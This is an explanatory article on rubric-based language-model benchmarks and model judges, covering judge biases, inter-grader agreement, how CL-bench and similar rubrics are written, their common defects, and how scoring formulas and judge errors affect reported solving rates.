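# Rubric-based benchmarks for language models and the use of models as judges

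## What a rubric benchmark is and how graders are compared

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to test and compare these programs. Many benchmark tasks now require long answers that have no single correct wording. The task below is invented and much shorter than a real one, but it has the same parts.

A library has two rules about late books. Rule 4 sets a charge of 20 cents for each day a book is late. Rule 5 exempts the days on which the library closes, and it closes on Sundays. A member had a book due on Friday and brought it back the following Tuesday. The model must work out what the member owes and explain why. It answers: "The book came back four days late. Under Rule 4 the member owes 80 cents." A grader then goes through three yes/no questions:

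1. Does the answer state that the member owes 60 cents? No.
2. Does the answer leave Sunday out of the count? No.
3. Does the answer name the rule that sets the daily charge? Yes.

The whole list is a *rubric*, each requirement in it is an *item*, and a benchmark that scores answers against such lists is a rubric benchmark. People can do the checking, but a benchmark may need many thousands of verdicts, so its builders usually give the work to a second language model, the *judge*. Many papers call an item a "criterion" and some call it "a rubric", while the judge is also called a "grader", "autograder" or "verifier". Real rubrics are longer than three lines. *CL-bench* (2026) has an average of 14.6 items for each task in which a model must apply a supplied system of rules. Benchmarks also differ in how they turn the verdicts into a score, so the library answer could earn a third of the credit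 or none.

### Why an answer key is not enough

The oldest automatic method is exact match, in which a program compares the answer with a stored key. It works for multiple choice. On the library task, it would reject "sixty cents" if the key held "60 cents", and it could not check the explanation. Test builders can still use exact match by converting the task to multiple choice, but then they measure something else. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, cites an experiment in which help from GPT-4 raised law students' scores by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but did not raise their essay scores.

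Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU are less strict. They count the words and word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. But "The member owes 80 cents" shares four of its five words with "The member owes 60 cents", and a correct answer in different wording may share hardly any. Nagl reports that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated with ROUGE at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. In a separate study of case-law analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, calls both exact match and ROUGE increasingly obsolete for long, complex answers.

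### Three ways of judging

A language model can recognise the same point in different words, which is the main reason to use one as a judge. It can pick the better of two answers, give a single answer an overall grade, or check that answer item by item. Researchers can also give the judge a reference solution for any of these tasks.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied comparison and overall grading. Comparison suits small differences, but the order of the answers can sway the judge. When the researchers showed judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Length also swayed some judges. The researchers padded 23 answers by restating a list without adding information, and Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, against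 8.7% for GPT-4. These rates are out of date because the models are from 2023, but researchers still study the biases. To reduce the effect of order, an evaluator can ask for the verdict twice, with the answers swapped, and record a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of judgments, which already grows with the square of the number of models because every model is compared with every other.

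Overall grading gives each answer a single score instead of comparing answers in pairs. The score doesn't show why an answer lost points, so a 6 out of 10 could mean that the model missed Rule 5 or merely that it wrote badly. Zheng and colleagues also warned that absolute grades may shift when the judge model changes, and may fail to separate answers of nearly equal quality.

Item-by-item checking gives the judge a narrower task. The prompt printed in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) requires the judge to output YES or NO and to disregard its own opinions and any outside knowledge. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge returns true or false for each item, with a brief justification that cites the relevant passage. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this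 kind of grading, calls the judge separately for each item to prevent halo effects, in which a good impression on one point influences the verdict on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) covers both separate calls and the alternative of showing the judge all the items at once.

A judge that follows such narrow instructions faithfully cannot penalise a mistake that no item mentions. If the library answer had also cancelled the member's card, the three items above would have produced the same score.

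Researchers still disagree about whether rubric items or pairwise comparisons give better measurements. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to assess answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either compared answers in pairs or scored them with a rubric written by legal experts. The mean rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the pairwise choices and 0.150 for the rubric scores. Comparison was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per judgment, against 4.73 for rubric scoring.

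The gap is very large, but length accounts for a good part of it, since the better answers tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which answer in a pair was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. They add that thorough legal work may need more words. The result is good evidence that these rubrics missed differences that the instructions had created, because answers of different quality earned the same points on about three-quarters of item-level comparisons. It is weaker evidence that the lawyers' choices tracked quality.

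Nagl points out that a bare preference ranks an answer against others but includes no reasons tied to a standard, and no grade that still holds when the other answers change. A developer who wants to know what a model got wrong needs the individual rubric items.

### From essay marking to expert-written rubrics

Rubrics come from education, where disagreement between graders was a problem long before computers did any grading. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), many judges graded the same set of student papers, and more than half the variability in the grades came from random error or readers' individual preferences. Haswell's review essay *Paul B. Diederich?* dates Diederich's analytical scale for student essays to 1966. On an analytical scale, the grader scores several qualities separately rather than giving the single overall mark used in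 holistic grading.

Also in 1966, Ellis Batten Page argued that computers could score essays, and two years later he published results from Project Essay Grade. Programs of this kind measured surface features, such as the number of words or subordinate clauses, and fitted a formula that predicted human graders' marks. Commercial use grew in the late 1990s. Critics reported that some systems gave high scores to gibberish, as one would expect if a program measures features that usually accompany good writing. Rubrics raise the same concern, because their items can also reward the superficial features of a good answer.

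Language models took over the grading in 2023. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and used GPT-4 as a judge. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Chance agreement would be 50%. G-Eval, from the same year, had the judge write evaluation steps and then fill in a scoring form. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), classes MT-Bench as holistic and G-Eval as analytic. It adds a finer category, atomic, in which every item is a yes/no proposition.

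By 2025 several groups were paying experts to write rubrics for each task separately. Chen and colleagues give these figures for four of the resulting benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What models must do | Who wrote the rubrics | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Reproduce machine-learning papers | Developed with the papers' own authors | 8,316 |
| HealthBench | Respond in health conversations | 262 physicians | 48,562 |
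| ResearchRubrics | Write long research reports | Human experts, over 2,800 hours of work | 2,593 |
| ProfBench | Carry out expert professional tasks | 38 experts | 7,347 |

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench covers 5,000 conversations, and its physicians worked across 60 countries. ProfBench barred its experts from using any language model while they wrote because, the survey reports, quality estimates were inflated when the same model wrote a rubric and did the scoring. But expert labour on this scale is expensive, and many later benchmarks let a model draft the items and have people review them.

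### Reliability, validity and kappa

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent gradings give the same result. Human graders are often unreliable. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts on an 18-point scale. The graders had a model solution but no points scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average.

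*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is said to measure. Reliability does not guarantee validity. If the three items in the library task instead checked only whether the answer names a rule, states how many days late the book was, and gives an amount in cents, careful graders would agree perfectly that the answer meets all three. It would earn full marks even though it overcharges the member by 20 cents.

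Something similar may have happened in a real exam. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, a model judge scored three model-written judgments from the exam for the country's public-procurement appeals board. The judge had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it awarded 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given the same judgments 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The sample is tiny, and it is unclear from the scores whether the criteria left out the errors or the judge overlooked them. No one tested whether an explicit deduction for such errors would have closed the gap.

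Graders can also agree because they share similar biases. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human graders on 20 datasets, and they caution that such biases may make models and people seem aligned. If both favour long answers, for example, adding more graders of either kind will not reveal this bias.

The simplest measure of agreement between two graders is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which they coincide. Some of that agreement is luck, and *Cohen's kappa* takes it out:

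kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the raw figure. Chance agreement is what would result if each grader kept their own proportion of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. It equals the product of the two graders' shares of yeses plus the product of their shares of noes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, and a negative value means agreement below that level. For GPT-4o, Bavaresco and colleagues found values from 0.84 on one test of instruction following to −0.24 on a set of conversations rated for safety.

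The correction for chance matters most when nearly all answers fail, as they do on hard benchmarks. If almost no model meets a certain item, a grader who writes "no" every time without reading will match a careful grader on almost every answer, so raw agreement will be high. But chance agreement will be exactly as high, so the numerator is zero and so is kappa. If both graders write "no" every time, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. This is appropriate because such data cannot show whether either grader would recognise a good answer.

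Raw agreement and kappa can leave different impressions even in less lopsided data. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge research reports from three AI systems against 931 items. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53, which the researchers call moderate.

How useful a rubric score is therefore depends on whether graders agree that an answer meets the items, and on whether the items capture what matters in the task. Kappa measures only agreement. To check the items themselves, researchers need evidence from outside the rubric, such as the Polish committee's own marks.

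## How rubrics for rule systems and procedures are written

How well a rubric captures what matters in a task depends on who writes it, what they work from and who checks it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, describe this process for *CL-bench*, released in February 2026, and print more than a dozen complete rubrics. The benchmark tests whether a model can learn something new from a document and apply it. It has 500 documents (called contexts), 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubric items.

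In a *rule-system task*, the model applies a supplied set of rules, such as those of a game, a programming language or a legal code. In a *procedural task*, it carries out a supplied procedure, such as a product manual or a workflow. These make up just over half of the tasks:

| Category | Contexts | Tasks | Items | Average items per task | Most items in one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule systems | 140 | 566 | 8,286 | 14.6 | 75 |
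| Procedures | 100 | 471 | 9,486 | 20.1 | 59 |
| Specialist knowledge | 190 | 663 | 11,099 | 16.7 | 74 |
| Data analysis and simulation | 70 | 199 | 2,736 | 13.7 | 114 |

Procedural tasks have the longest rubrics on average, probably because each step of a procedure can become an item.

### From source document to rubric

Experts first prepare a context that contains everything a model needs for the tasks. They then write several tasks for that context and, finally, a rubric of yes/no items for each task. In the benchmark, 51.1% of tasks build on the solution to an earlier task in the same context.

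All this takes about 20 hours per context, and the average context has 63.2 items. That time includes work on the document and the tasks, so the experts must spend less than 19 minutes per item on average.

The source material has to be unfamiliar, since a model that already knew the rules could pass without reading them. Experts invent some of it, such as a fictional country's legal system and precedents. They adapt some from real material, for instance by changing a mathematical definition or a technical specification. The rest is real but obscure or very recent, such as the manual for a new product.

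Dou and colleagues tested whether the tasks depended on their contexts by removing the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of these, compared with 23.7% of the full benchmark with contexts included, so the tasks clearly depend on the documents. But the result would be the same if the rubric items asked for unimportant details, because a model can't guess those either.

Invented rules also make a rubric harder to review. A tax lawyer might spot a mistake in an item about real tax law from memory, but would have to check an item about an invented tax code against the document. The contexts for rule-system tasks average several thousand words.

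### What the items check

Dou and colleagues list six things that their rubric items cover. The examples below come from rubrics in the paper and are only illustrative, because an item can belong under more than one heading.

| What the item checks | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Give a film's production budget as $447 million net or $533 million gross |
| Computational accuracy | Propose a timetable with 17 credits, the most the student can still take |
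| Judgment | Don't claim to predict which species will die out within ten years, because the source has no data for this |
| Procedure | Confirm the user's age before giving exercise advice |
| Completeness | Name all 12 characters who speak in the first act of a play |
| Format | Summarise the rules of a game in exactly ten points |

The timetable item shows that a short item can test whether a model combines two rules. A law school allows 13 to 18 credits per semester and 29 to 32 per year. A student who took 15 credits last semester wants one timetable with the fewest credits possible and one with the most. GPT-5.2 proposed a maximum of 18, which fits the semester rule but brings the year to 33. The correct maximum is 17, and a judge can check the answer by looking for that number.

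The researchers had the items double-checked and also verified random samples. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts who had not written the tasks reviewed whether each item was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed that the items were justified 93.9% of the time.

That is a good result for single items, but a rubric has many of them. If reviewers objected to *CL-bench* items at the same rate, and each objection were independent, a rule-system rubric of average length would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one disputed item, and a procedural rubric of average length would have about a 72% chance. Disputed items probably cluster in the same rubrics, which would lower these figures, and the true objection rate for *CL-bench* could be higher or lower.

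### A board game and a drone delivery

One rule-system task in *CL-bench* is about Twisted Cryptids, a board game in which the players are legendary creatures. The model receives the rulebook and a video transcript, more than 150,000 characters in all. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, tells the model to teach the rules and act as host. The user says this is their first game and asks what Sightings Cards do.

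The rubric has 14 items. Among other things, they require the answer to:

- name the four types of card, which are Decoys, Hoaxes, Silhouettes and Real Deals;
- state when players can reveal a card;
- explain how a revealed card wins or loses Myth, the game's points;
- list the steps of a reveal in order;
- state that each player has nine cards, in three stacks;
- state that an unrevealed Real Deal can earn 7 Myth at the end of the game.

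Nearly all of this is in the rulebook, and a judge can check most of it by looking for a stated fact, which should make the verdicts fairly consistent. But a model could pass most of the items by copying the right pages. None of the items just listed requires the model to apply a rule, for example by working out the score for a particular card.

The drone task, which Dou and colleagues present in simplified form, does require application. The context is the technical documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, and the model must turn an operator's requests into commands. The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. They also insist on using `force_launch_override()`, a command that would skip the safety checks but does not exist in the documentation. The system prompt instructs the model to refuse unsafe requests and offer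 a safe alternative that uses only documented commands.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused the override, correctly pointing out that it was undocumented. But its alternative left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, the command that requests the legally required airspace clearance, and never filled in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of four items, so it failed the task under the benchmark's all-or-nothing rule.

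A rubric that checked only for the refusal would have passed this answer. The refusal was probably the easier part, since the model only had to notice that a command was missing from the documentation. To write a usable plan, it had to find the airspace command elsewhere in the document and realise that it applied. The rubric items on the alternative plan therefore test whether the model can apply the procedure as well as whether it is cautious.

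### Items that contain their own answers

The first item in the library rubric needs to give the amount of the charge, 60 cents. If it asked only whether the answer states the correct charge, a judge could work out the amount from the library's rules but would have to guess without them.

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a follow-up with 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, notes and activity logs, gives its judge only the answer and the rubric items. When the researchers also supplied the task and the context, the judge tended to make more mistakes in following its grading instructions. They also thought the extra material might make its verdicts more subjective. Annotators therefore had to write items that a judge could check without any other source. For example, one item for a task about a game log lists the gold held by all ten participants at the five-minute mark, starting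 with 1,350 and 1,753, so the judge only has to compare these numbers with the answer.

Grading also takes less compute this way, because the judge doesn't have to read a long document for every answer. The original *CL-bench* judge uses the same two inputs.

The drawback is that accurate grading now depends on the item's writer getting the answer right. If the writer of the library rubric had forgotten about Sunday and written "80 cents", the judge would reject every correct answer and accept the wrong one. A better judge or a second judge wouldn't help, because both would grade against the same wrong number. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one such item makes any model that answers correctly fail the whole task.

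A rubric can also penalize a valid solution by requiring intermediate results from one particular method. In one *CL-bench* task, the model receives the positions of an electron as it spirals through a magnetic field and must find the angle at which it entered. The rubric requires the final answer, 27.0 degrees, and two intermediate speeds calculated from the first step of the data. A model could use an equally valid method, calculating the sideways speed from the spiral's radius and the time per turn, and arrive at the same angle, but it would miss the rubric items for the two intermediate speeds.

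Writers can allow for other answers by listing them, as in the film-budget item, or by adding "for example". With "for example", the judge has to decide how much variation to accept, and the example sometimes becomes a requirement. One system prompt in *CL-bench* sets up a fitness assistant called SpartanAI for women aged 18 to 70. An item requires the assistant to describe its purpose briefly, for example, that it helps women of those ages with strength training. Gemini 3 Pro introduced itself as a companion for getting "fitter and stronger through strength training". Dou and colleagues counted the item as failed because the introduction did not mention women aged 18 to 70.

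Some requirements are also very hard to write in a self-contained way. In a task about EZ Lang, a simple programming language described in the context, one item requires code without syntax errors, and another requires the syntax in the supplied documentation. The judge doesn't have the documentation, so it can guess from the general look of the code or from the one forbidden construction that the item mentions, but it can't reliably check the rest. Running the program would show whether the syntax is correct. In another task, about the supply of gallium, an item forbids numbers that are absent from a research article, which the judge can't see either.

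### Agreed standards and shared rubrics

Other benchmarks settle more of the requirements before anyone writes an individual rubric. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, collected 649 questions on Chinese law, some from real requests for legal advice and some in the style of professional exams. The rubrics contain 12,337 items. Before writing them, legal experts agreed on standards for eight situations that come up repeatedly:

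- urgent legal procedures;
- missing information;
- differences between jurisdictions;
- work with legal documents;
- adapting the answer to the user;
- legal uncertainty;
- the depth of the reasoning;
- ethics and safety.

For example, the standards set out what a good answer should do when a client leaves out an important fact, so different experts should write similar items for similar gaps. The experts also write items for the facts and law of each question. Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for things an answer should avoid.

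The experts also follow six principles. Each item must be legally correct, unambiguous, and limited to what the question calls for. Together, the items should cover the main parts of an ideal answer without testing the same point twice. Each item should also test one thing, allow only a yes or a no, and be checkable from the answer alone.

These rules are sensible, but the paper's worked example breaks two of them. A car's owner has mortgaged it to B, pledged it to C and failed to pay D for repairs. The question is in what order the three get paid when someone sells the car. The answer correctly gives the order as D, B, C.

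One item requires the answer to cite Article 456 of the Civil Code and to state that D's kind of claim comes first. The answer states the rule but not the article number, so it receives no points for the item. Yet the principle of testing one thing at a time specifically warns against combining a citation with other requirements.

The answer's 26 points come from three other items: 8 for putting D first, 8 for putting B ahead of C, and 10 for giving the full order, which follows from the other two. If the answer had put D last, it would have lost the points for D's position and for the full order, and a separate negative item would have deducted points for reversing the priority.

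Chen and colleagues also tested their rubrics on three Qwen3 models of very different sizes. They expected the largest model to score best and the smallest to score worst. They flagged a question when its scores clearly broke this order or failed to separate better answers from worse ones. An AI system then looked for vague or overly broad rubric items and proposed fixes, which legal experts reviewed. The team dropped questions that still did not separate the models well enough.

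This is an easy way to find broken items, but it also favours items on which larger models do better, whatever the reason. If the largest model also wrote the longest answers, items that reward length would pass the check easily. A sound question on which all three models do equally badly might be dropped. The benchmark's ability to rank models therefore comes partly from how the team selected the questions, which makes it weaker evidence that the items measure legal skill.

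Annotating the 872 questions cost about $154,000. A different expert carried out each of the three rounds of annotation, and each round cost $44.1 to $73.5 per question.

*FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of writing rubrics by sharing each one between several tasks. It covers 20 kinds of financial work, such as analysing a company's accounts or calculating an insurance payout. Each kind has six cases and one 100-point rubric, which follows the professional procedure for that work. One expert drafts the rubric, and a second applies it to all six cases to check whether the items fit, cover the necessary steps and agree with the reference answers. The two experts resolve any problems before the models run.

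The second expert has to do more than read the items and agree that they look reasonable. An item that sounds fine in general may make no sense for a particular company, and this is easier to notice when grading that company's case.

A shared rubric can't contain the answers, because they differ from case to case. The judge therefore receives the case files as well, whereas *CL-bench Life* withholds the source material from its judge to avoid long inputs. Providing the files avoids writing a wrong number into a rubric item, but the judge has to handle the long inputs and understand the accounts well enough to find the right number itself.

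The rubric for analysing accounts has 27 items on the task and five on the quality of the report. Its points include 8 for checking the data, 15 for profitability, 12 for the quality of the company's assets and 13 for cash flow. The rules specify what earns full, partial or no credit, when an item applies and how far a number may be off. Partial credit suits a calculation with the right method and a small slip, which would get either full credit or none on a yes/no item. But partial credit also makes the judge's decision less clear-cut, which the yes/no principle in *LexRubric* is meant to avoid.

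The rules also define critical failures. Deng and colleagues count breaches of financial compliance separately from the quality score, so a breach stays visible even when a polished report earns a high average. These breaches include invented data, firm conclusions from too little information, and promises that a bank will approve a loan. The rubrics also allow different wording and structure when the analysis is correct, which makes the judge somewhat less likely to mark down an answer merely because it looks unlike the reference.

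### Common defects

In the *CL-bench* paper, Dou and colleagues present 16 cases to show how models behave, mostly when they fail. In several of these cases, the rubric is also flawed. The cases illustrate what goes wrong with rubrics in practice, but they can't show how common each defect is because the researchers chose them to illustrate model behavior.

Some rubric items require content that neither the user nor the system prompt asked for. In one rule-system task, the user pastes in the rules of a fantasy board game and asks for a summary, and the request doesn't mention players or abilities. The system prompt calls for exactly ten one-sentence points and states that the summary need not be comprehensive or very detailed. Yet the rubric has separate items on attack modifiers, advantage and disadvantage, the main conditions, elemental powers, area attacks, monster behaviour and summoned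 creatures.

GPT-5.2 wrote its ten sentences and mentioned several of these topics. It failed because the rubric required it to explain the mechanics "rather than listing them", in the researchers' words. A model that read the instructions literally could not have known about this requirement. *LexRubric*'s rule against excessive requirements would exclude several of these items.

Items can also conflict. Another user supplies part of an Ontario regulation on lifts and asks which corporation it keeps mentioning. The excerpt doesn't define the term. GPT-5.1 named the Technical Standards and Safety Authority and attributed the name to its own knowledge, which the system prompt allowed it to use. One item requires the name and even gives it as an example. Other items require the answer to state that the excerpt does not identify the corporation, and not to rely on a name that the excerpt does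 not support. To meet all of these items, an answer would have to name the authority without asserting that it is the corporation. Dou and colleagues failed the model for identifying the corporation.

In some rubrics, one mistake can fail many items. In one example, a recipe assistant that must avoid dairy and peanuts is asked for oxtail macaroni cheese. GPT-5.2 correctly declined to use dairy, but it offered general cooking advice instead of a dairy-free recipe. Of the 14 items, 11 are about the recipe, including its ingredients, steps, preparation time, servings and title, so they all fail when there is no recipe. This makes no difference under all-or-nothing scoring, where one failed item is enough to fail the answer. If the score were the share of items met, the answer would lose 11 of the 14 points for a single bad decision. One of the other three items is for leaving out peanuts, which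 an answer without a recipe meets automatically.

Small requirements can also outweigh the main decision. In a procedural task about the board game Wingspan, the user has three bird cards and wants to play them all in as few turns as possible. GPT-5.1 found a four-turn plan, with one turn to lay eggs and one for each bird. Only one of the 11 rubric items tests whether the plan uses the fewest turns. Others require a friendly tone, five to seven sentences, a restatement of the starting position and a count of resources after each turn.

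According to Dou and colleagues, the answer failed on the restatement, the length, the resource count and an opening phrase. The user did set a length limit, and the answer broke it. The other failures are less convincing. The user never asked for a restatement. The phrase seems to be "Of course!", which the rubric gives only as an example of a friendly tone. And the answer does state how many eggs and worms remain after each of the first three turns, then uses up both.

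This answer has four failures, so it meets at most seven of the 11 items. A plan that wasted a turn but satisfied everything else would meet ten. Scoring by the share of items met would therefore put the worse plan well ahead, while all-or-nothing scoring would fail both. Giving the important items larger weights would help if the experts can agree on which items are important.

Long rubrics can favour long answers even when no item mentions length. The Twisted Cryptids question is one sentence from a beginner, and a short explanation with an offer to say more might be the most helpful answer. That answer would miss many of the 14 items. A model that recited everything in the rulebook about the cards would score much higher, and none of the ten items in the published sample penalises unnecessary detail.

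Headings can have a similar effect. In one task, the user asks what can be inferred from a set of sentences about people pushing boxes. The system prompt tells the model to reply in JSON, a structured data format, unless the user explicitly requests otherwise. The rubric requires plain text with bold headings, including "Variants" and "Constants". Eight of its 14 items concern the substance, such as the direction the box moves or the fact that the force always comes from a person, but each requires the point to appear under one of those two headings. A judge that read the items literally could fail a JSON answer on all eight, even if every observation in it were correct.

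## How a rubric turns an answer into a score

A score depends on the judge's instructions and on the formula that combines its verdicts. Dou and colleagues publish the full prompt for the *CL-bench* judge, GPT-5.1. They instruct the judge to grade like a strict teacher and then give it only the rubric and the answer.

### The judge prompt in CL-bench

The prompt sets out three steps:

1. List every explicit requirement in the rubric, including those on format, content, quantity and order. Also identify "implicit requirements", such as language style and logical structure, and decide what would satisfy each one.
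2. Check the answer against each requirement.
3. Review the grading for skipped requirements, leniency, speculation and any mismatch between the reasons and the score.

The judge returns a written rationale, a yes or no for each requirement in the rubric, and an overall score of 1 or 0. An answer gets 1 only if it fully satisfies every requirement. The code repository, Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench family*, sets the judge to low reasoning effort by default, which limits how long it works before responding. The judge grades only the final answer and does not see the tested model's reasoning.

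The instruction about implicit requirements is hard to reconcile with the rest of the prompt. A score of 1 depends on the requirements "listed" in the rubric, and the yes/no list covers only those. If the judge finds fault with an answer's tone but no item mentions tone, it could ignore the problem, write "no" for a loosely related item, or write "yes" for every item and still give a 0. Different judges could reasonably choose different options, and an answer could fail for a reason that isn't in the rubric.

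A program can make the overall score agree with the judge's findings on each requirement. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, automatically fails a run if the judge marks any requirement as failed. This rule changed the judge's own verdict in only two of 840 runs, so open contradictions were rare with that judge and prompt. The rule does not test whether the individual findings were right.

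Like any judge that checks only the listed items, the *CL-bench* judge can't penalise a mistake that no item covers. It also can't detect that an answer ignored part of the user's request unless an item repeats that part. Because it sees only the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same verdict as a correct calculation unless an item requires the working.

### Three scoring formulas

Suppose a rubric has n items. For each item, let v be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The two simplest scores are:

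all-or-nothing score = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

share of items met = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

A single zero makes the first score zero, whereas in the second it costs only one nth of the credit.

HealthBench, the medical benchmark, uses a weighted score instead. As in *LexRubric*, each item carries between −10 and 10 points, written p below, and an answer that "meets" a negative item loses points:

weighted score = (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ) / (sum of the positive points)

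The penalties don't count towards the points available, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a very bad one can fall below 0. HealthBench averages these scores over all its conversations and only then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1.

The drone answer met two of its four rubric items and missed the ones on the airspace request and the delivery details. *CL-bench* doesn't weight its items, so the weighted scores below use assumed weights: 5 points for each item the answer met, 10 for the airspace request and 5 for the delivery details. The last row adds an invented item that deducts 10 points if the plan launches the drone without clearance.

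| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 | 0% |
| Share of items met | 2 / 4 | 50% |
| Weighted | (5 + 5) / 25 | 40% |
| Weighted, with the penalty | (5 + 5 − 10) / 25 | 0% |

The score depends heavily on the weights. If the items the answer met were worth 10 points each and the others 5, the weighted score without the penalty would be 67%. As in the *LexRubric* example, the penalty counts one mistake against the answer twice. An expert may intend this for a safety failure, but it is easy to do by accident.

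A lenient judge raises the score when it wrongly marks an ordinary item as met, but lowers the score when the item is negative.

### How judge errors add up

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a fully correct answer passes only if the judge gets every item right. If the judge wrongly rejects an item the answer meets with probability r, and its errors are independent, the chance of passing a rubric with n items is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 20 items, about the average for a procedural task in *CL-bench*, a fully correct answer passes 82% of the time if r is 1% and 36% of the time if r is 5%.

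| Items in the rubric | Correct answers that pass, 1% wrongly rejected | Correct answers that pass, 5% wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 15 | 86% | 46% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 75 | 47% | 2% |

The last row matches the longest rubric for a rule-system task. These percentages are also the highest expected solving rates that even a perfect model could reach with such a judge.

When an answer must meet every item to pass, wrongly accepting unmet items does much less damage than wrongly rejecting met ones. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of unmet items and never rejects a met one, an answer that misses one of 20 items has a 5% chance of passing. An answer that misses two has a 0.25% chance, because the judge must wrongly accept both. If the judge also wrongly rejects 5% of met items, the answer with one miss passes less than 2% of the time, because the judge must also accept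 the other 19 items.

Equal error rates therefore don't cancel. For example, of 100 answers to tasks with 20 items each, 20 might be fully correct, 15 might miss one item and the rest might miss more. A judge that marks 5% of met items as unmet and 5% of unmet items as met would pass about seven of the correct answers and, on average, fewer than one of the others. The reported solving rate would be between 7% and 8% instead of 20%. The share of items met would change much less, with a true share of 76% reported as about 73%.

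All these figures assume independent errors, but real errors may follow a pattern. Suppose again that the judge wrongly rejects 5% of met items in 20-item rubrics. If it rejects every item for one correct answer in 20 and makes no mistakes on the others, 95% of correct answers pass. If every rubric instead contains one badly worded item that the judge always rejects, no correct answer passes. The error rate per item is 5% in both cases, so you can't tell from that rate alone how far off the solving rate is.

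Repeated grading reduces random errors. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the *CL-bench* procedure so that the judge assesses each item separately, three times, and the majority verdict counts. If each verdict had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time, and a correct answer to a 20-item task would pass 86% of the time instead of 36%. But repeated grading doesn't help if the judge misreads a badly worded item the same way each time.

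A lower pass mark is another option. If a 20-item task required only 19 items, a fully correct answer would pass 98% of the time at a 1% error rate and 74% at 5%. But an answer could then omit any one item, including the airspace request, and still pass.

### Solving rates and near misses

In the original *CL-bench* paper, Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%. Here are six of the ten, with each figure averaged over three runs:

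| Model | All tasks | Rule systems | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 19.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 17.7% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.8% | 14.2% |

Among the rule-system tasks, every model solved more than 29% of those based on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most models solved less than 15% of those based on invented mathematical systems.

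GPT-5.1's overall rate had a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points across the three runs, so the result is repeatable. But the same judge graded every run, so the standard deviation would not reflect mistakes the judge makes consistently.

These models all date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the table is a poor guide to what models can do now. Epoch AI, a research group that follows the benchmark's public leaderboard, also uses the all-or-nothing solving rate as its main figure, so newer results on that leaderboard are just as sensitive to single verdicts.

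*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports both the solving rate and the share of items met. GPT-5.1 was run at medium reasoning effort, so its solving rate is slightly below the one in the original paper. The paper also tests a method called PSCI, in which the model, without ever seeing the rubric, lists the requirements it finds in the task and its document, writes a draft, checks the draft against its own list and repairs it.

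| Model | Items met | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with PSCI | 81.1% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.4% | 14.1% |

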